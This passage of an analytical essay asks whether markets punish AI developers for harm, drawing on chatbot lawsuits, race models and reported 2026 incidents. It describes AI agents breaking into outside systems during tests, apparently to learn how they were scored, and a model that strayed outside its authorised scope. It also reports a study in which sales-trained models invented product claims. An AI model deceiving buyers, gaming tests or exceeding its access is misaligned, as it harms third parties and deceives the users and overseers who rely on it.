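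A federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward in May 2025. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents' case was still pending when Character.AI agreed to settle.

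These allegations do not establish that chatbots caused the deaths. A person in crisis may talk to a chatbot because of the crisis, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot. But if the allegations are true, the cases show why lost sales would be a weak safeguard. The families say the teenagers were devoted users whose dependence made them return more often, so a company watching its usage figures would have counted these conversations as a success.

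Other customers had little chance of noticing the problem. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was more than a million of its roughly 800 million weekly users, but the other 99.85% would learn nothing from their own conversations about how the chatbot treated those people. There is also no sign that customers left in large numbers after the lawsuits. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in spring 2025, had put weekly users at 500 million. The product was improving and spreading quickly, so growth could have hidden some loss of customers, but not a large one.

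OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. The timing suggests that lawsuits, press coverage and pressure from politicians influenced these changes more than lost subscriptions did. People at a company may also act because a death horrifies them, even without market pressure.

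### When the buyer wants to persuade someone else

A shop that pays for AI-written advertisements may be satisfied with a model that deceives its customers if false claims sell better. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to compete for sales makes it less honest. The title comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

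El and Zou used two small open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. In the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote competing pitches, with instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o mini, another language model, played 20 customers with different biographies, each of whom chose a pitch. The researchers then trained the seller on the pitches that most customers had chosen. In a variant they call text feedback, the seller also learned to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign statements for political candidates and with social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the source texts.

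The table gives the results of text feedback for false or misleading claims. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the original model, instead of the 50% expected by chance.

| Task | Model | Gain in contests (points) | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
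| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. Nobody had rewarded the model for lying as such, but the simulated customers saw only the pitches, so an invented detail could win them over and they had no way to catch it.

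Winning and lying are less closely linked than the title of "Moloch's Bargain" suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but hardly sold any better, while Llama's social media posts won more readers and became more accurate. The abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is a relative increase from a low starting rate, and amounts to about one more misleading pitch in every 300.

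El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign rhetoric increased again, but false claims in campaign statements did not change on average, and posts that encouraged harmful behavior became slightly less common. The result for sales looks fairly robust, while the results for elections and social media depend on the audience.

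To check whether the gain in sales was real, they also had human participants compare pitches from the trained and original versions of Llama. The participants preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. But neither they nor the simulated customers ever received the product. A real buyer who wanted silicone and got something else could return the case and leave a bad review. The experiment therefore leaves out the repeat business on which Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation depends. It shows what competition rewards before buyers find out whether a claim is true, which matters most for claims they can never check.

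AI providers can refuse to supply this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, the company's service rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training a model for sales or social media.

### What a buyer can see and wants

A programmer who asks for working code finds out within minutes if it doesn't run. Customers notice and dislike this kind of failure, so AI developers that want to keep them have a strong incentive to fix it. Invented facts are harder to notice. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers wanted real cases, but they didn't learn that these were fake until their opponents couldn't find them. Customers pay for accuracy, but a model that only sounds accurate may sell nearly as well to those who don't check.

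People may want candor in general but dislike it when they get it. Someone might choose an honest chatbot in advance and then rate its answers poorly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once flattery becomes visible. Publishing a flattery score for each model might help, as hygiene cards did for restaurants, and the measure in their study shows that researchers could produce one. The score would probably be most useful to parents and employers choosing for someone else, since they aren't the ones being flattered.

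Where users can't judge the product, they might still judge whoever inspects it. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model a market in which users decide whether to adopt an AI system without knowing if its developer has made it safe. Let x be the share of users who adopt, z the share of regulators who enforce the rules, u the penalty for an unsafe product and c the extra cost of a safe one. Developers gain by being safe only if

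u · x · z > c

If no regulator enforces the rules, developers never gain by being safe, however many users adopt AI. In the basic version of the model, enforcement costs regulators money and gains them nothing, so they neglect it. Safe development can survive if enforcement is not too expensive and users know the regulators' records and refuse to adopt AI where enforcement is lax. The model simplifies a great deal, and few people check a regulator's record before choosing a chatbot. But a company's purchasing department could do something similar by asking who tested an AI system and how good their earlier tests were.

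Even a fully informed buyer may not want some kinds of safety. When a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, it mostly protects strangers who may never have used it, while the customer who asked counts the refusal as a defect. Honest customers are also annoyed when a cautious model mistakes their requests for dangerous ones.

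## Did the market punish the AI incidents of 2026?

When an AI model helps with a cyberattack, the damage to the victims is external harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat such harm as a market failure in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI by an international group of experts. They argue that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, a user can use AI to make intimate images of someone without their consent, which causes distress to the person shown.

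Suppose that isolating its tests better would cost a developer $20 million and cut the chance of a serious break-in at another company by 5 percentage points. A break-in would do $1 billion of damage to outsiders and cost the developer $100 million in repairs and lost time. Counting everyone's losses, the precaution is worth 5% of $1.1 billion, or $55 million, so it is well worth taking. But the developer counts only its own losses. Let φ be what it loses through departing customers, a lower valuation, lawsuits and fines, as a share of the damage to outsiders. The precaution is then worth

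0.05 × ($100 million + φ × $1 billion)

to the developer, which is more than $20 million only if φ is above 30%.

### Break-ins that no customer had ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the test scored them than to steal the answers.

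At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during tests since April. It reported a fourth incident in September. Meta's and Google's models also entered outside companies' systems during tests. An OpenAI agent opened files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

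The break-ins at Hugging Face and the other companies happened while developers were testing their models, not while customers were using them, although some of the models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, were already on sale. Most of the victims were also not customers in any way that mattered. Hugging Face could have stopped buying from OpenAI, but it hadn't been attacked through anything it bought.

The best-known incidents are a fairly good test of market discipline because buyers and investors could easily learn about them. Newspapers named OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks of the disclosures. If buyers punish companies for harming strangers, some sign of it should have appeared by the autumn. The smaller incidents are a weaker test, since many of the 100 organizations may have learned of them only because OpenAI searched its own records.

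### Customers kept buying

OpenAI's sales seem to have risen sharply after the attack. The Business Times reported on August 13 that its revenue run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, had passed $40 billion. On September 29, Axios put its annual recurring revenue, a similar measure, near $70 billion. Both figures are unaudited, and the second came from unnamed sources. A 75% rise in seven weeks is so steep that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

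Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and the timing could suggest that the market was punishing the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), which covers the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cites Bloomberg's figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth fell from nearly 150% to 45%.

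Most of the slowdown may have come after July. Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's run rate had topped $65 billion by the end of that month. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67 billion a year, which suggests only modest growth in August and September, just after Anthropic disclosed its break-ins. The comparison is rough because run rate and booked revenue can be calculated differently, and the third-quarter figure is unaudited.

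Mowshowitz offers other explanations for the weak quarter: people disliked several recent Claude models, Anthropic's Fable model had data-retention issues, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. All of these affect the customer directly. He also says that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI. That is hard to explain if customers were punishing break-ins, because OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. New products make the comparison less certain, since a popular launch could have hidden the loss of some customers who cared about the incidents. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and OpenAI began rolling out Astra on September 3.

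Customers who did care about the incidents had few safer alternatives. Los Angeles diners could choose a restaurant with a better grade, but a business that wanted to leave OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident would naturally consider Anthropic, Google or Meta, whose models had all broken into someone's systems too. Lost sales can discipline an industry only if customers can see that at least one seller is safer than the others.

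Customers may have reacted mildly because the incidents did little lasting damage, as a defender of markets might argue, and a heavy penalty for a small harm would be wasteful. If so, the 2026 incidents can't show whether customers would punish a developer severely for something much worse.

### Investors worried about other things

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in its March funding round and at $1.25 trillion, 47% more, in the round that began closing in November. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says the company first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. OpenAI had raised about $11 billion and might reach $20 billion. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) gives the original target valuation as $1.5 trillion.

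So investors valued OpenAI at $150 billion to $250 billion less than it had hoped. That would be a harsh punishment if the incidents explained the whole shortfall, but Bloomberg attributes the colder mood to the cost of AI infrastructure, a fall in technology shares, and fears that the midterm elections would bring new obstacles to building data centers. The timing supports this. When Bloomberg reported the $1.4 trillion target on September 29, investors already knew about the Hugging Face incident and another that month. Something later must have lowered the price, unless OpenAI's target had been unrealistic from the start.

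Anthropic's IPO on November 19 is better evidence, because thousands of investors could buy the shares and the prospectus described the dangers. According to Hindustan Times, the filing cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of AI acting in unintended ways. It also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still paid $83 a share, above the initial range of $70 to $78, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

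The investors The Korea Times describes worried about whether the enormous spending on infrastructure would pay off. They had not overlooked the incidents. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interviewee named Rolfes called models going rogue "a real investment risk", but saw it as an operational problem that grows as agents get more autonomy. The offering doesn't show how much more the shares would have sold for without the break-ins.

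Shareholders also have little power over Anthropic beyond selling their shares. A single share that the founders control carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. This protects careless managers as well as those who want to delay a profitable model.

A prospectus has to tell investors what could reduce the value of their shares, so it covers harm to strangers mainly where that harm might also hurt the company. Anthropic warns in its filing that failing to manage AI safety could damage its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also lists Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk factor, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks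 to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. Anthropic used the form as intended, but his complaint describes external harm well.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed in their securities filings when each incident began and in their next filing. The filings covered failures of AI systems far more often than harm to society. The results suggest that companies add missing risks to their filings only where someone can hold them to account. The study leaves open whether the incidents missing from the filings cost the companies nothing or created financial risks that they should have reported.

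### What share prices can and cannot reveal

After an air crash, economists could look up how the airline's share price moved that day. They can't do this for OpenAI, which is still private, or for Anthropic's incidents, which came before its shares began trading. Google and Meta are listed, but AI is only part of their business, so a small effect would be hard to find among the other things that move their share prices.

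Evidence from other companies is thin. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found that share prices at five American firms fell by an average of 21% in the short term after AI incidents, adjusted for the shares' expected movement. That is roughly ten times the fall for airlines after accidents involving pilot error. But with only five firms, one collapse could account for most of the average. Banks also depend heavily on their customers' trust, so their losses may be a poor guide to those of a developer whose agents break into somebody else's computers.

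Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether investors demand a higher return from companies exposed to AI risks, as they should if they dislike those risks and can't avoid them by holding many different shares. She used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to build daily measures of news about four kinds of AI risk: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social and environmental harm. She then checked whether shares that moved with each kind of news earned higher returns.

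Only the misinformation measure had a reliable effect. The shares most sensitive to it earned about half a percent more per month than the least sensitive ones, after standard adjustments. But the measure peaked mainly when governments acted on AI, such as when the European Union passed its AI Act. Shen therefore thinks the measure tracks how clear AI policy is, and that companies that invest heavily are the most exposed to changes in it. On this reading, investors paid more attention to governments than to misinformation.

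News about misuse had no reliable effect on returns. This doesn't show that investors ignore misuse, because if it hurts only one company, they can protect themselves by also owning shares in others. The affected company's shares might still fall sharply. The articles Shen studied also stop at the end of 2025, before any of the break-ins.

### Officials and employees

In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. President Trump rejected binding limits on AI, and at the end of September six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls.

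Voters may have had more influence on investors than these officials did. The Korea Times says AI "arguably" contributed to the Democrats' victory in the midterms, where opposition to data centers was a factor. Technology shares then fell because investors feared an AI slowdown. The break-ins may have added to the public's unease, but residents who object to a data center usually do so because of local concerns such as electricity and water.

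There is less evidence about how employees reacted. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September, giving up unvested shares, and warned that AI could kill everyone. Frontier developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so losing many of them could hurt a company more than losing many ordinary customers. But Coxon is only one researcher, and pressure inside a company rarely becomes public.

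### The developers did stop some work

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet.

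That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI barred internet access, had teams of agents search its defenses for weaknesses, fixed what they found, and resumed training on October 1. It announced this on October 23. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had described weaknesses they found when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its main safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

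OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

All this is evidence against the view that a company chasing profit will never slow down for safety. But the pauses were short, and each company decided when to end its own. By contrast, Boeing could not put the 737 MAX back into service until regulators were satisfied, which took 20 months in the United States.

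### Why did they stop?

The shelved model is the case that market discipline explains best. A business that uses an AI agent to tidy its accounts does not want the agent to enter a supplier's network without permission, if only because the supplier might sue. The buyer and the supplier both want to prevent this, and the developer could find the fault before selling the product.

Lost sales are a poor explanation for the pauses in training. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly rising when it paused training in September. OpenAI says the pause began around September 20, several days before the press reported it, so the company was not simply reacting to bad headlines. It may have expected them, though. A company that has just been in the news for one break-in has good reason to fear a second, and the reputation theory depends on that kind of foresight. OpenAI also had a technical reason to stop,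 because agents that look for ways around a test give misleading results, and their developer learns less about what it has built.

Legal exposure probably mattered too. People who break into computers can go to prison, but courts have hardly begun to decide who is responsible when an AI agent does it during a test. Bengio and colleagues note that harm from AI can be difficult to trace to a particular design choice and that responsibility is spread over several companies. The spread of responsibility is less of a problem here, since the same company often built the agents and ran the test. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This is weak evidence that the company fears such lawsuits, because companies going public routinely list every risk their lawyers can identify.

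The prospect of regulation is a somewhat better explanation for OpenAI's pause. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9, while it was under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack. A company loses less from a voluntary pause than from a longer one imposed by Congress, so pausing makes sense if it persuades Congress not to act. Investors' behavior also suggests that politics can affect a company's valuation more easily than a break-in can. But Trump's opposition made strict federal rules unlikely in the near term, and OpenAI had paused well before the midterms changed the outlook.

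The people in charge may also have stopped because they thought continuing was dangerous. On the day of the IPO, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will not slow the pace of the frontier unless the whole industry does. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic means to hold back a model it considers unsafe while otherwise keeping up with its rivals. Investors have not yet seen what it would do if it couldn't do both.

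## Do competing AI developers spend too little on safety?

A company can want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose two firms are racing to build a very powerful AI system, and the first to build it gets a prize worth 100. A disaster would leave both firms with nothing. If both are careful, they have equal odds of winning and the chance of disaster is 2%, so each can expect 98% of 50, or 49. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time, but the chance of disaster rises to 10%. The rushing firm can then expect 72 and the careful one 18. If both rush, their odds are equal again, but the chance of disaster is 20%, so each can expect 40.

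Each firm does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 72 instead of 49 if its rival is careful, and 40 instead of 18 if its rival rushes. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both firms rush and get 40 each, although each would get 49 if both were careful.

Now suppose the firms will split the prize evenly, whoever arrives first.

| | Winner takes the prize | Firms split the prize |
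|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 49 each | 49 each |
| One rushes | 72 for the one that rushes, 18 for the other | 45 each |
| Both rush | 40 each | 40 each |

If the firms split the prize evenly, each does better by being careful, whatever the other does. The technology is just as dangerous and the firms are just as selfish, but there is no longer a reward for being first. Even a small reward makes rushing the better choice again, whatever the other does. This happens, for example, when the firms split 80% of the prize and the winner takes the other 20%.

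Firms can spend too little on safety for their own good or for everyone else's. These two firms spend too little for their own good, since both would gain from an agreement that forced them to be careful. Suppose outsiders would also lose 1,000 in a disaster. If both firms rush instead of being careful, the firms lose 18 in total and outsiders lose 180. An agreement strict enough for the firms may therefore not be strict enough for outsiders.

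### What a team gives up to win

A race model is a mathematical model of firms that trade safety for speed because the first to finish wins a prize. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and if e = 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

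Suppose no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s · e to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 rather than 1 − e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

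s = μ / (e · n)

or full safety if the right side is more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team raises it to 67%. If the two teams had only half as much enmity, it would fall to zero.

More information makes this race more dangerous. If both teams learn how capable everyone is, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

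Sharing the prize reduces the enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a pledge by developers to donate much of any enormous profits to good causes. If firms regard such a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, pledging 62.5% of the prize halves the effective enmity. Firms often gained by signing the pledge, especially when the race was dangerous. But in this version of the model, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and the winner's AI might be powerful enough to let it break its pledge and obstruct the courts.

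*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

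For example, suppose a rival is already racing, with a 50% chance of a disaster in which a second firm's owners would lose 200. If the second firm stays out, its owners' expected loss is 100. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 55%, but the firm has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100 if there is no disaster. Its owners' expected loss is then 0.55 × 200 − 0.45 × 50, or 87.5, so the firm joins, although its owners would be better off if nobody raced. On this account, an executive who warns of catastrophe and asks for regulation while spending billions on development can be sincere, though an insincere one could do the same.

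### Firms that can watch each other

In those models, firms choose once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms keep developing their technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. The danger comes from advancing the leading technology, so once both firms have stopped, they keep their profits without further risk.

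Suppose another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 3% if its rival stood still. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the risk of disaster in that month is below 3%. Neither firm continues past the point where the risk equals the percentage gain in profits, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. The leading technology also gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it. In several versions of the model, the monopolist's stopping point is close to that upper limit, so competition adds little danger when firms can see each other. But even a monopolist stops only when the risk threatens its own profits.

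The firms also have to trust each other. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Disaster is also certain if each puts too high a probability on its rival never stopping. Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can even do harm for a while, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof instead of stopping first.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information makes the race more dangerous because teams learn how close the race is but can't respond to each other's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped. An inspector who confirms that a company has paused might therefore make a race safer, while a public ranking of the companies' abilities might make it more dangerous.

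A second paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, lets firms speed up and slow down at will while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. The danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the risk per year is constant once it begins, two level firms gain more by keeping pace with safety than by racing together when that risk is above

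(1 − g) · (α − β)

If the two developers' profits would grow by 10% a year when both race, and safety research moves at half the developers' top speed, the threshold is 5% a year.

Whether they pace depends on the danger. When it is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone. At intermediate levels both racing and pacing are equilibria, and when the danger is high only pacing is. The two-firm example works the same way. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40% when one firm rushes and 60% when both do. A firm with a careful rival now does slightly better by being careful too (49 against 48), but a firm whose rival rushes still does better by rushing (20 against 12), so each will be careful only if it expects the other to be. If the chance is still 40% when one firm rushes but 80% when both do, each does better by being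 careful whatever its rival does.

The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise argues that the shared danger changes the firms' incentives. But firms respond to the danger they believe in, so an executive who thinks catastrophe very unlikely will race even if the true risk is high enough to make a slower pace the better choice.

Internal deployment makes pacing harder, because the longer a developer can hide its newest abilities, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh assume that hidden abilities are harmless until the developer deploys them. That assumption is too optimistic, because the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test.

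### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much racing speeds up AI development. Its model covers a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Moving faster makes a lab more likely to win a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake.

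Let V be the amount of hazard that one more month of delay removes, where 0.01 is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe when risks are small. Under a common rule, a limit that binds every lab, the best pace for the labs as a group is the one where V equals the monthly discount rate r. A lab acting alone slows only until

V = N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

where N is the number of labs, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. The first term appears because each of N labs counts only one Nth of the hazard that it adds. The second is what a lab gains by taking the prize from its rivals. With Gan's numbers, a common rule accepts another month of delay if it removes 0.0025 of hazard. A racing lab accepts it only if it removes 0.083, which is 33 times as much. Three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance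 of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 6%.

Many of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore estimates how strong the pull of the prize would have to be for labs to race, but it is not evidence that they do. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%, but a racing lab's hurdle is only about 7 times the common rule's. If the chance is below about 12%, or the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose to spend half their computing power on research.

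The common rule would also almost stop capability research, leaving it 0.06% of computing power. If the rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%. Delay helps because safety researchers use the extra time. If they learned nothing, slower development would only prolong the danger, so racing labs wouldn't choose it and a common rule wouldn't require it.

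Gan's model also leaves customers out of the labs' payoffs, so it has no market discipline, and it fixes safety's share of computing power at 5%. When Gan raises that share to 25% for every lab, racing labs also put more into capability research, much as Peltzman thought protected drivers would drive faster. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits speed. The White House Accord covers safety controls but not speed, so it doesn't slow the race in this model.

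### If one company slows down

Models differ on how rivals respond when one company holds back. In the first version of the two-firm example, the rival rushes anyway. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down too if the company can convincingly commit to holding back, and that everyone may gain. In Gan's model, if one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three labs.

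If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may even speed up. Their better chance of winning gives them more to lose in a disaster, which is a reason to slow down, but they may also be in a closer contest with each other, which is a reason to speed up. In Gan's model, they slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would keep without winning it, where N is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs, but the prize must be worth more than three times that amount with three labs and more than eight times with four.

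Which company slows down may also matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race in which falling behind pushed participants toward unsafe choices. If companies behave similarly, a slowdown by the leader should reduce unsafe choices more than a slowdown by a follower. But the race was short, an unsafe choice put only the participant's own payoff at risk, and the researchers found the pattern in analyses they had not planned in advance.

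### Does safety cost speed?

All these models depend on some conflict between safety and speed, but much safety work also improves the product, as training AI systems to follow instructions did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should therefore lead developers to spend considerable amounts on preventing many kinds of accident. It also argues that frontier developers neglect research into possible catastrophes, and cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those reports show haste but don't establish how much testing would have been enough.

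More safety research need not delay a lab much. By Gan's formulas, a lab that moved 5% of its computing power from capability research to safety would double its safety effort and finish only about 0.6 months later. Its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 32%. If the same lab waited a year while its two rivals continued, its chance would fall to about 17%. This suggests that racing developers skimp less on money for safety research than on time to wait for its results, although the calculation ignores any shortage of good researchers.

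### How much is being first worth?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by months rather than years. A company that arrives first may therefore have little time to profit before customers can get something similar more cheaply. Early success also doesn't seem to guarantee a lasting lead. OpenAI's ChatGPT made chatbots popular, yet Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026. But few business buyers in Menlo's survey switched suppliers, which suggests that an early lead is worth something.

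A lead of a few months could matter much more once AI does most of the research. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. When the leader finishes, a rival three months behind has made only half the progress. If the leader can use those three months to pull further ahead, copying will not remove the prize for being first.

Nobody knows whether such a takeoff will happen, but believing in it is enough to make developers race. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* assumes that developers' leaders think whoever wins will practically decide humanity's fate. If the leaders are wrong, they may take risks for power that winning would not give them.

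### Would a monopoly be safer?

A single owner of both firms in the example would make both careful, since it would expect 98 instead of 80. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) presents the argument that a monopoly held by a responsible developer would give society time to understand and regulate the technology. Fewer developers would also be easier to monitor. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four.

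But a monopolist still has no reason to count harm to outsiders. Suppose the owner could raise the prize from 100 to 110 by letting one firm rush to finish early, but this raised the chance of disaster from 2% to 10%. The owner would accept the extra risk because its expected prize would rise from 98 to 99. Outsiders would lose 1,000 in a disaster, so their expected loss would rise by 80. A monopolist would also feel less pressure to fix the everyday faults that make customers leave.

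Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that when fewer firms compete, they may spend part of any extra resources on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests both limiting the number of competitors and providing financial support. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see value in a publicly funded project that puts safety before speed, which could make private rivals more cautious.

In Gan's model, complete openness also removes the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. They would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, which preserves part of the head start. Published findings also reach foreign developers and people who would misuse them.

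### A pledge, a letter and an essay

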